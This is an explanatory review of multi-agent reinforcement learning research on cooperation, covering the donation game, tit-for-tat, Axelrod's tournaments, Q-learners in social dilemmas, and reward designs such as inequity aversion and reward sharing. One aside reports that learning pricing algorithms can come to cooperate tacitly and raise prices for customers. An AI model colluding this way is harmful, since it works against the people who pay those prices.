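# Can AI agents be taught cooperation and reciprocity?

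## What do cooperation, reciprocity and trust mean for a machine that learns?

In multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by acting in a shared environment, so what one gains depends partly on what the others do. Much of the field is about cooperation, or how programs with partly conflicting interests might come to help one another, return favours, and rely on the partners who deserve it. The basic concepts come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on other parties' choices, and from evolutionary biology, where researchers have long asked how helping could survive among creatures that compete.

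### Learning from reward

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and acts in it. It chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the weights by trial and error. The agent acts without being shown the right action and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions more likely when higher reward followed them. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes methods that estimate the future reward of each action from methods that adjust the policy directly. In both, a partner's welfare affects what the agent learns only if the designer included it in the reward or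 if it happens to change the agent's own reward.

Learning is harder when a second agent is also learning, because each improvement in one agent's policy changes the other's environment. How much harder depends on how the two agents' rewards relate. Suppose two robots carry a table and each receives a point when it arrives. Neither can gain by letting go, so their only problem is coordination. Du and colleagues explain that a shared reward gives them little help with this, since it does not show whose action earned it. In a mixed-motive setting, each agent has its own reward, and the rewards conflict in some respects and agree in others. Such settings include social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. Success at carrying the table is no evidence of how the robots would behave in a social dilemma, because neither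 had anything to gain by failing the other.

Even a small conflict of interest can leave both agents worse off. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. The overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent receives that number as its payoff, and the agent that chose the lower number gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and its partner then does better by going lower still. The only equilibrium, meaning a point where no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, is for both to choose 0, which gives each a payoff of 2.

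### One round of the donation game

The donation game is a simpler dilemma that is enough for most purposes. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) calls it the most basic model of reciprocity. Two players choose at the same moment whether to help each other (cooperate) or not (defect). A player who helps loses c and gives the partner b, where b is larger than c. Here, c is 1 and b is 3.

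| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A does not help** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | both get 0 |

If B helps, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by helping. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by helping. Either way, A does better by 1 if it defects. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* expresses this as two inequalities, b > b − c and 0 > −c, which hold for any positive cost c. The size of the benefit b doesn't matter, so A would still do better by defecting even if its help were worth 3,000 to B. B is in the same position, so both defect and get 0, when they could each have had 2 by helping. An agent that learns only from its own reward also tends to end up defecting.

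### When there may be another round

Now let the game continue with probability d after each round, and let B play tit-for-tat: help in the first round, then do whatever A did in the round before. A's help in any given round now has exactly two effects on A. It costs 1 at once, and if another round comes, it brings B's help, worth 3. The expected return is therefore 3d, and helping pays whenever 3d is greater than 1, that is, when d exceeds one third. In general the condition is

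d × b > c, or d > c/b.

The same comparison applies in every round, so when d is above one third, no other plan beats steady help. Defecting from the start, defecting once and making up, and alternating all do worse. If d is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then expect 20 each, while a player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If d is 0.2, steady help brings 2.5, which is less than the defector's 3.

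Cooperation requires that another round always remain possible, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. If both players know which round is last, both defect in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

The threshold shows when two tit-for-tat players have no reason to switch strategies, but it doesn't explain how they came to play tit-for-tat. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at any d, because helping such a partner brings nothing back. Conitzer and Oesterheld point to the folk theorems, a family of results showing that repeated games generally have a vast number of equilibria, good and bad, without indicating which one to play. Axelrod's answer to how reciprocity gets started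 is clustering. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses, but a few who meet each other often enough can prosper. With the numbers above and d at 0.9, a tit-for-tat player gets 20 from each meeting with another tit-for-tat player and −1 from each meeting with a defector, while a defector gets 3 and 0 from the same partners. Tit-for-tat therefore comes out ahead when more than one partner in eighteen plays it.

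The same arithmetic shows a second weakness. After B defects, tit-for-tat requires A to retaliate. But if B also plays tit-for-tat and d is above one third, A would do better to help anyway and end the cycle of retaliation. A self-interested player would then rather not carry out the threat that sustains cooperation. In game theory terms, the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

For a learning machine, tit-for-tat is a very small policy. LaPorte and colleagues write such rules as four probabilities that a player helps after both players helped, after only that player did, after only the partner did, and after neither did. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and constant defection is (0, 0, 0, 0). An agent that neither observes nor remembers the previous round cannot represent tit-for-tat, however long it trains.

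### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the class of games that includes the donation game. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. Every program played every other. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the fourteen entries, collected the most points. Axelrod then ran a larger tournament whose entrants knew the results of the first, and tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it cooperates as long as the other side does, answers a defection promptly, returns to cooperation afterwards, and behaves clearly enough for a partner to recognise the pattern and adapt to it.

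As *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* stresses, tit-for-tat can never finish a match ahead of its partner; in the donation game it ends level or exactly 4 points behind. Its total was high because it scored so well with other cooperative programs. Its success therefore depended on who else entered, and there is now good evidence on how much. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code for all 63 strategies running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. Most of the others went to a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which can break out of mutual retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that look random or hostile. The field was unusually cooperative, with cooperation in 75% of moves, partly because many entrants had designed their programs with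 tit-for-tat in mind.

When Knight and colleagues put the 63 strategies into a field of 272, Borufsen's was the best of the originals, in sixteenth place. Automatic search procedures, rather than people, had tuned eleven of the top sixteen for high scores. These eleven cooperated in roughly 70 to 80% of their moves. The leading strategies cooperated strongly with each other and much less with the low-ranking ones, which they appear to have exploited. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) found no single best strategy in some 45,600 tournaments among samples of 195 strategies. Axelrod had advised players not to envy a partner's score and not to be too clever. Glynatsi and colleagues revised this advice to allow cleverness and a little envy, and they recommend cooperating about as often as the surrounding population does.

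Tit-for-tat also performs badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and A defects once by accident. In the next round, B copies that defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and then they swap roles. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes this alternation, which lasts until another error breaks it. In the donation game, each player's payoff then alternates between 3 and −1, averaging 1 per round instead of 2. Further errors can restore cooperation or lead both players to defect, and over a long enough game the average stays at 1 however rare the errors are. In the replayed tournament, Knight and colleagues found that flipping 1% of moves cut cooperation from 75% to 65% and pushed tit-for-tat below tenth place.

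Generous tit-for-tat repairs much of the damage by helping with probability x even after a defection. If x is one third, the quarrel ends after three rounds on average. But with this strategy, a partner's help raises the chance of help in return only from x to 1, so a selfish partner gains from helping only when d × (1 − x) × 3 is greater than 1. In a very long game, where d is close to 1, x must stay below two thirds, or the partner will do better by defecting.

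### Reciprocity through others, and trust

All of this is direct reciprocity, in which a player treats a partner according to how that partner treated them. In indirect reciprocity, a player treats a partner according to how that partner is known to have treated others. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* separates two rules that a group needs for this, one for how to act towards someone with a given reputation and one for how each action changes the actor's reputation. With such rules, a player can still benefit from helping a stranger they will never meet again.

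Trust is different from cooperation and reciprocity, and economists study it with a two-player game. A sender has 10 units and may pass any of them to a receiver. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes on, and the receiver then decides how much, if any, to return. If the sender passes on all 10 and the receiver returns half of the 30, both end up with 15. But the receiver moves last, so in a single round a receiver who cares only about its own payoff keeps everything, and a sender who foresees this passes on nothing. As in the donation game, the sender gives up 1 unit for every 3 the receiver gains, but here the sender must move first. Trust can reasonably be defined as making oneself vulnerable in this way, in the expectation that the other player will not exploit it.

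Sending makes sense only if the sender expects a good enough return. If a receiver either returns half or keeps everything, sending all 10 is profitable on average when the chance of a return is above two thirds. Always sending would let receivers exploit the machine, while never sending would forgo every gain. Trusting with discrimination means sending when the evidence about this particular receiver puts the chance of a return above the threshold. A machine's "expectation" can simply be a policy that responds to signs of what the partner will do.

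Axelrod argues that reciprocity requires neither trust nor altruism, and that successful strategies can draw cooperation even from an egoist. In the trench warfare of the First World War, he notes, soldiers on both sides held their fire for long periods as long as the enemy did the same. This was possible because the same small units faced each other for months, and each could hit back.

### What "taught to cooperate" can mean

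If an egoist can cooperate, cooperation alone reveals little about what an agent has learned. The definition of a cooperative agent is also unsettled. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of a Cooperative AI Foundation course, calls a formal definition "tricky" and adds that most people would probably choose an AI assistant that protects their own interests over one that always puts the common good first.

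Claims that someone has taught an AI system to cooperate usually mean one of three things. The most modest is that the agent cooperates in the environment where it trained, with the partners it trained with. A stronger claim is that it has a strategy that works with strangers. Du and colleagues describe what this takes: the agent must cooperate with partners who reciprocate, withstand those who try to exploit it, and work out which are which, and it will hardly learn to do so unless it meets sufficiently diverse behaviour in training. The most ambitious claim is that the agent has acquired a lasting concern for others, so that what happens to the partner carries weight in its choices even when nothing comes back. (For a machine this need not imply any feeling.)

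The donation game shows how much these differ. Four hypothetical agents have all trained with tit-for-tat partners in long games. The first always helps. The second plays tit-for-tat. The third has an accurate picture of its partner and the rules, and does whatever maximises its own total payoff. The fourth adds half of its partner's payoff to its own when it chooses.

| Situation | Always helps | Tit-for-tat | Maximises own payoff | Counts half of partner's payoff |
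|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long game, tit-for-tat partner | helps | helps | helps | helps |
| Long game, partner never helps | keeps helping | helps once, then stops | does not help | keeps helping |
| Single round, nobody will find out | helps | helps | does not help | helps |
| Single round, help is worthless to the partner | helps | helps | does not help | does not help |

During training, each of the four agents helps in every round and earns 2, so more data from that environment could not tell them apart. Evidence for the modest claim is therefore not evidence for the ambitious one, because even the agent that cares only about its own payoff helps every time. A single unobserved round would expose that agent, and a round in which help does the partner no good would distinguish concern from habit. Even then, a subtler habit could produce the behavior in the last column, so confidence has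 to come from many unfamiliar situations.

An agent can also care about its partner and still have an unsound strategy. The agent in the last column keeps helping a partner who never helps, because with each act it loses 1 but counts half of the partner's gain of 3, so an exploiter could take advantage of it indefinitely. The machine-tuned strategies at the top of Knight and colleagues' large tournament play well without such concern. They score well in a varied field, although they had trained against many of the programs in it, and their success comes partly at the expense of weaker programs.

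Whether a concern lasts depends partly on whether the agent is still learning. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes static agents, whose training ends before deployment, from agents that keep learning in use. A static agent keeps its policy, good or bad. If an agent keeps learning from its own reward, cooperation that depended on partners returning favours can disappear once it meets partners who do not.

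## Why do agents that learn only from their own reward often stop cooperating?

In the repeated donation game, the partner's reactions mainly determine whether an agent that keeps learning from its own reward continues to cooperate.

### What one act of help earns

Suppose A helps B in one round, which costs A c at once. Let r be the amount by which this raises the probability that B helps in the next round. If B helps with probability 0.7 after A has helped and 0.3 after A has not, r is 0.4. The next round happens with probability d and B's help is worth b, so the expected return is d × r × b, and A's own reward favours helping only when

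d × r × b > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, r must exceed about 0.37. Against tit-for-tat r is 1, which brings back the earlier condition d × b > c. (The formula is exact when B reacts only to A's latest move. If the reaction lasts for several rounds, the later effects count too.)

An untrained partner acts more or less at random, so its r is close to 0, far below 0.37. Suppose both agents start by helping half the time, regardless of what the other did. Each averages 1 per round. If A learns to stop helping, its average rises to 1.5 and B's falls to −0.5. B can then raise its own average to 0 by stopping too, which also brings A down to 0. Each agent gained 0.5 from its own change, but both end up 1 worse off than when they started. They also no longer generate the experience that could have taught them reciprocity, because a partner that never helps has an r of exactly 0. None of this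 depends on the kind of network, so the same pressure acts on a language model trained only on its own score.

### A changing partner and several resting points

The agents in this example are naive learners, meaning that each learns from its own reward and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a kind of bounded rationality, since neither agent reasons about what the other is learning. Treating the partner as fixed keeps training simple, but the partner's behavior changes because it is learning too.

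Most of the experiments below use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each situation. After every round, it moves one estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, plays the role of d. Du and colleagues note that Q-learning provably finds the best policy under certain conditions, but the proof applies to a single agent in an environment whose rules stay the same, which is not the case when the agent's partner is also learning.

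By a rough calculation, if B's r is 0.4, it would have to stay there for thousands of rounds before A could reliably tell that helping is better than not helping. Helping is worth only 0.9 × 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.08 more, and B's response is partly chance, so A gets back either 0 or 2.7 after any single act. To tell an average difference of 0.08 from luck (at two standard errors), A would need some 1,900 rounds in which it helped and as many in which it did not. B is learning during all of those rounds, so its r may no longer be 0.4 by the end.

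Even if both agents settle, more than one outcome is possible. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) study two learners that remember one round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and occasionally try a random action. When random actions are rare, only three strategies are stable if both agents use the same one. The last column below applies their formulas to the donation game.

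| Both agents play | Each helps | After one accidental defection | Stable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | never | nothing changes | d has any value |
| Grim trigger | only if both helped last round | both defect until they happen to help at the same moment | d is above 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | only if both made the same choice last round | both defect once, then both help again | d is above 1/2 |

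Tit-for-tat is missing from the table because a learner that still explores can discover that retaliating doesn't increase its reward. Win-stay, lose-shift is the only one of the three strategies that keeps cooperation going despite mistakes, and it requires the most patient agents. If each agent picks at random in 10% of rounds, the threshold for d rises to about 0.62. At d = 0.9 all three strategies are stable, so where two learners end up also depends on where they start. Two agents that begin by ignoring each other start close to always defect.

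### Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against each other

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) separated the effect of a responsive partner from the effect of a changing one by training various Q-learners against either fixed tit-for-tat or another Q-learner. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which means cooperating steadily when future rewards carry enough weight. The condition predicts this result because tit-for-tat has the highest possible r and never changes.

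Learning against another learner was harder. Sandholm and Crites attributed this to the other learner's changing behavior and to its lack of a built-in policy for encouraging cooperation, which tit-for-tat had. The agents that did best used longer histories, explored for longer, and stored their estimates in tables instead of recurrent neural networks. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vassiliades and Christodoulou, 2010) reports that the 1996 runs reached mutual cooperation in 50% of the final rounds, after 62.5 million rounds of play. The failure was therefore partial, but cooperating half the time after tens of millions of rounds with one partner is not very useful.

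### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a matrix game, cooperating is a single move. Leibo and colleagues studied what happens when agents must also learn how to cooperate or defect through long sequences of actions. They built two small grid worlds and used them to train pairs of deep Q-networks, which are Q-learners that store their estimates in a neural network.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when removed agents stayed out longer. When the firing rate changed during learning, it almost always rose.

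In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when a wolf could be farther away and still count as nearby. Some pairs met up before the hunt, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to more capable agents being better at learning complicated behaviour. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, which hardly involves the other agent. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it requires coordination. On this account, capability by itself predicts neither cooperation nor aggression. They compared only two network sizes, both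 tiny by current standards, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the size.

In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards (a higher d) defected more readily. In Gathering, this is probably because firing the beam takes time now but lets the agent collect apples undisturbed later. A high d makes future rewards count for more, and where the partner does not return favours, those rewards can come from defecting. Patient agents stayed peaceful only when apples were so abundant that one agent could not collect them all.

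### When simple learners do cooperate

Naive learners do sometimes end up cooperating. Barfuss and Meylahn started 1,000 pairs from random estimates, with a discount factor of 0.98 and 1% exploration, and by the end the pairs almost always cooperated. The random start probably helps because it gives each agent an arbitrary rule from the first round. Some of these rules happen to respond to the partner's last move, so r is not always 0 the way it is between two indifferent agents.

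Barfuss and Meylahn then separated the effects of different parts of the learning process. If each agent switches straight to its best reply, at most 1.6% of starting points lead to win-stay, lose-shift. If the agents learn in small steps, without sampling noise and with little exploration, the share rises to between 40 and 50%. Adding back the noise of learning from limited experience raises it above 80%. They suspect that chance fluctuations move pairs of agents out of the two less cooperative strategies more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift. To reach the 80% level, agents needed on the order of 100,000 steps when they learned from stored batches of experience and a million when they updated after every round.

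More recent results are less encouraging. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learners with people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. The learners were trained in twelve versions of the game, 1,000 pairs for each, with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95 and three levels of reward for mutual cooperation. With the paper's standard settings, the algorithms never cooperated in more than 60% of rounds, while people reached up to 90%. At a discount factor of 0.75 and the middle reward, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms 0.35%, even though cooperation is an equilibrium there.

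More exploration can raise or lower cooperation. When Kasberger and colleagues increased it greatly, cooperation rose only where the discount factor and the reward were both very high, and there the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people in two versions. Elsewhere, cooperation mostly fell. This fits the condition reasonably well, because random moves give an agent more chances to notice a response but also make its own behaviour less responsive.

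The algorithms that did cooperate often used tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. The use of tit-for-tat does not necessarily contradict Barfuss and Meylahn, because the algorithms gradually stopped exploring in these runs, and a learner that no longer makes mistakes is unlikely to discover the rule's weakness. Other algorithms learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, which produces cooperation in every second round. This alternating strategy vanished and grim trigger became common when the algorithms trained with changing partners in larger groups.

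Researchers still dispute how much the settings matter. Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, got more cooperation from a high learning rate and a low discount factor, the reverse of what Barfuss and Meylahn recommend. They also altered the rewards and used a different exploration method, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, claims that Q-learners cooperate or defect mean little without the settings. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) finds a more general pattern, in which the share of cooperative strategies among Q-learners is related to how far the game's payoffs lie beyond the minimum that grim trigger requires.

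Cooperation can even appear without any memory of the partner's moves. Kasberger and colleagues point to earlier work in which memoryless Q-learners cooperated although mutual defection was the only equilibrium. The two agents' estimates became coupled, rising and falling together, and this periodically brought both back to cooperation. The derivation of d × r × b assumes that B's policy stays put while A decides, so it leaves out responses that come through B's learning. (Part of the interest in such effects comes from pricing algorithms, where cooperation between sellers means higher prices for customers.)

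Environmental risk can also give agents a reason to cooperate when reciprocity is absent. Suppose B helps half the time whatever A does, and each defection by A has a 25% chance of ending the game for good. With d at 0.9, steady help is worth 5 to A and steady defection about 4.6, so A should help even though r is 0. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) lists a 2020 paper by Barfuss, Donges and colleagues on this kind of situation, where caring for the future can make collective action possible under a risk of collapse. In the donation game, the risk doesn't deter A if B never helps, because A then has nothing to lose when the game ends. A collapse that does damage of its own, such as the loss of a fishery both depend on, would still deter A.

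### What a designer can change

A designer might alter any term in the condition, most directly the cost and benefit. Vassiliades and Christodoulou had an automatic search adjust the payoffs that two Q-learners received, while keeping the game a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation reached a probability of only 0.12 after 1,000 rounds with the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments, but came close to 1 with the best payoffs the search found. These gave 3.01 for mutual cooperation and −41.04 for mutual defection, so that helping cost about 3 and a partner's help was worth about 47. An r of 0.08 is then enough to meet the condition. This can't fully explain the result, because the search also favoured a mixture of positive and negative payoffs, and adding a constant to every payoff could change their signs without changing the incentives. But the experiment shows that the same simple learners can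 cooperate quickly when their internal rewards differ from the game's. A designer can also make the partner's gain count in the agent's own reward, which can make helping worthwhile even at r = 0.

A longer relationship helps only to a limited extent. Even as d approaches 1, r must exceed one third, so patience alone cannot make it profitable to help an indifferent partner. In the study by Kasberger and colleagues, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 at the highest reward lowered cooperation among both algorithms and people.

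Sandholm and Crites found the clearest success with partners that reliably returned favours, and every learner they tried did well with such a partner. A designer can supply these partners during training, but someone has to build them or find a way for them to emerge, and the agent may meet quite different partners later.

The agent must also be able to detect how its partner responds to it. To do this, it needs to observe what its partner did, remember its own last move, and try both actions often enough to compare them before the partner's behaviour changes much. With r at 0.4, the advantage of helping was only 0.08 per round, and detecting it took thousands of rounds. Against tit-for-tat the advantage is 1.7 per round, so a handful of rounds is enough. An agent could also influence what its partner learns, making the partner more responsive (a larger r) instead of waiting to meet a responsive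 one.

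## Can social motives be built into an agent's rewards?

A self-interested learner has reason to help only if its partner responds. A designer can add another reason by making the agent's training reward depend partly on what happens to its partner. The game's payoffs stay the same, so an agent can score well on its new reward while doing badly in the game.

### Adding up everyone's rewards

The simplest method is to give each agent the sum of all agents' rewards. In the donation game, A loses 1 and B gains 3 when A helps, so helping raises the sum by 2 whatever B does.

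| A's training reward | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 4 | 2 |
| **A does not help** | 2 | 0 |

Helping is now A's best action in every round, even one known to be the last, and two agents rewarded this way earn 2 each in the game. A doesn't need the full sum to prefer helping, because any weight above one third on B's payoff more than makes up for what A loses by helping.

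If B instead cares only about its own payoff, it can exploit A indefinitely, just as it could exploit the agent that counted half of its partner's payoff, because A's training reward is still 2 even though A loses 1 a round. B also has no reason to start helping, since A's help doesn't depend on what B does (A's r is 0).

Rewarding agents with the sum of their rewards also doesn't determine who does the work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. They gave each agent the average of both rewards, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. In all ten runs, one agent did all the cleaning while the other picked apples, and selfish pairs divided the work the same way in all ten of theirs. Averaging raised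 the pair's total reward per step from 0.12 to 0.18, but the free rider still had no reason to clean as long as its partner did.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) raise further objections in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. An agent may not have access to the others' rewards, for instance because they are private. It also gets harder to tell whose action earned a shared reward as the number of agents grows.

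### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues used a less generous motive, a dislike of unequal outcomes, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had put into a formula in 1999. For two players it is

own reward − α × (shortfall behind the partner) − β × (lead over the partner).

An agent that is ahead has no shortfall and one that is behind has no lead, so at most one penalty applies at a time. With several partners, the formula averages the penalties over them. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the α part envy and the β part guilt, though neither is more than a number subtracted from a reward. In the donation game the result is:

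| A's training reward | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2 | −1 − 4α |
| **A does not help** | 3 − 4β | 0 |

If B helps and A does not, A finishes 4 ahead and gets 3 − 4β, compared with 2 for helping in return. A therefore does better by helping when β is above 1/4. For a cost c and benefit b, the threshold is c/(b + c). If B does not help, A still does best by not helping, however strong its guilt or envy. Unlike an agent with summed rewards, A would stop helping a partner that never helps.

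The price is that A has to guess what B will do, because both helping and both defecting are now equilibria. If B helps with probability p, helping is better for A only when

p > (1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β).

With β at 1/2 and no envy (α = 0), p must exceed 1/2. With α at 1/2 as well, p must exceed 3/4. Two untrained agents that help at random half the time would then both learn to defect, even though neither wants to exploit a helper. For them to learn to help, β would have to exceed α by more than 1/2, but Fehr and Schmidt thought that α is larger than β in most people. Envy makes cooperation harder in this game because A's only possible response to a partner that gets ahead is to withhold its own help.

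### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested both motives in two games with five agents. Agents earn 1 for each apple they collect and can fine each other. A fine takes 1 from the agent that imposes it and 50 from its target. In Cleanup, waste builds up in the water supply and slows the growth of apples. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the orchard, so each agent would prefer the others to do it.

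In Harvest, agents have to leave some apples unpicked so that more will grow. A picked apple grows back with a probability of 5% per step if at least three others remain nearby, 2% if two do and 0.5% if one does. Once the agents have picked an area bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents trained only on their own rewards did badly in both games.

| | Guilt | Envy |
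|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | With five guilty agents, two clean steadily and the group collects many apples | No improvement |
| **Harvest** | Small improvement with five guilty agents | Large improvement, even with one envious agent among five |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can shrink its lead quickly by cleaning, which lets more apples grow for the others. Guilt about being ahead therefore gives it a direct incentive to clean. In Harvest, an envious agent fines whoever pulls ahead, and so punishes overpicking while it is happening. But the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained from the extra apples. Guilt avoided that loss but worked only when most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable".

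Part of the improvement comes from timing. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy penalty, its benefit disappeared. A selfish learner struggles to connect picking an apple now with a bare orchard much later, but the penalty comes as soon as it picks. The agents' restraint may therefore be due as much to this immediate feedback as to fairness.

Smaller games with buttons showed the two motives more directly. Guilty agents pressed a button that gave their own apples to a neighbour, even though they could only lose apples by doing so. Envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, even though they gained none themselves.

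### When everyone is an altruist

If every agent in a group wants the others to have all the reward, they can't all get what they want, because someone has to receive it. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) expresses an agent's motive as an angle. At 0° the agent wants all the reward for itself, at 45° it wants equal shares, and at 90° it wants everything to go to others. The agent receives its own reward minus a penalty that grows with the gap between its angle and the angle of the actual division. If two 90° agents help each other in the donation game, each gets 2, which is a 45° division, so both are penalized.

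McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a variant of Harvest. In all-altruist populations, most agents worked for the others and a few specialised in collecting apples. Populations with varied angles averaging 75° divided the reward far more evenly. The equality score below runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all agents get the same amount.

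| | Total reward, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup | Total reward, Harvest variant | Equality, Harvest variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 0°** | −10 | 0.16 | 588 | 0.90 |
| **All 45°** | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| **All 90°** | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| **Varied, average 75°** | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |

McKee and colleagues attribute the result to variety, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of the average angle. They trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, and the varied population in the last row has a different average from all three. A uniform population at 75° might have done as well. Among the varied populations, a wider spread of angles slightly raised the median agent's reward in the Harvest variant when the average angle was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup.

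Wei and colleagues tried to prevent the lopsided division with a formula that combines altruism and fairness. It gives the partner's future reward a weight of 0.7 and the agent's own 0.3, but an unequal split counts for little. With the settings they used in Cleanup, a future of 10 apples each is worth 10 to an agent. A future where the partner gets 20 and the agent none is worth about 3.4, and one where the agent gets 20 and the partner none is worth about 0.05. In a version of Cleanup where the cleaning tool failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, and total reward per step reached 0.31. In the ordinary version, both cleaned in six of ten runs. Their agents also collected the most in Harvest, though that comparison used a single random seed.

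### Random and uncertain reward sharing

All of these agents have fixed motives. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) changed its agents' motives from one episode to the next, in the hope that the agents would learn to reciprocate even when they had no social motive.

Before each episode, the training program divided the agents at random into groups, some of which could contain a single agent. Each agent's reward became a weighted average of the rewards in its group. The weights were drawn at random, so one partner's reward could count heavily toward an agent's own and another's hardly at all. Each agent saw the weights with random errors added, along with how large its errors tended to be. The size of the errors varied independently between agents, so one member of a pair could have almost exact information about how they shared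 rewards while the other had very little. An agent with little information had to judge from its partner's behavior whether they shared rewards.

Baker's two-player game was a donation game in which helping takes 2 points from the helper and gives the partner 4, with a 90% chance of another round. If the partner's payoff has a weight of more than a third in an agent's reward, helping raises that reward whatever the partner does. By a rough calculation, the random weights put an agent in this position in about three episodes out of eight. Training therefore provides partners that sometimes help and that differ enough to be worth watching, which two selfish learners lack.

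For the test, Baker switched off both the sharing and the errors, so that the agents played the original game for their own payoffs. Agents trained selfishly defected. Those trained with random sharing cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always helped. The result depended on several details:

- When both agents saw the same errors, they learned to defect.
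- When their errors differed but were of the same typical size, they cooperated, but often kept helping a constant defector.
- When teammates shared rewards equally and knew exactly who their teammates were, reciprocity never appeared.
- Earlier versions of the agents' own policies, which filled 10% of the places during training, were important for keeping reciprocity stable.

So the sharing alone did not produce discrimination between partners. The agents also needed a reason to find out whom they were dealing with.

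In a three-player version, two agents played at a time while the third watched. Agents often treated a partner according to how they had seen it treat others, which is indirect reciprocity. A harder test measured whether an agent would later favour a partner with which it had built a good record over one that always defected. Some training runs produced agents that cooperated up to 60% more with the good partner, but Baker describes this as far from perfect.

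Baker also looked at whether agents formed teams. In one game, five agents each chose a partner. Two agents who chose each other gained 2 each. If a choice was not returned, the chooser lost 2 and the chosen agent gained 1. Selfishly trained agents formed no pairs, but agents trained with random sharing formed pairs that usually lasted the whole episode. In Oasis, a simulated physical world with food for only two of three agents, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode were of the same agent, because the other two had learned to keep it away from the food.

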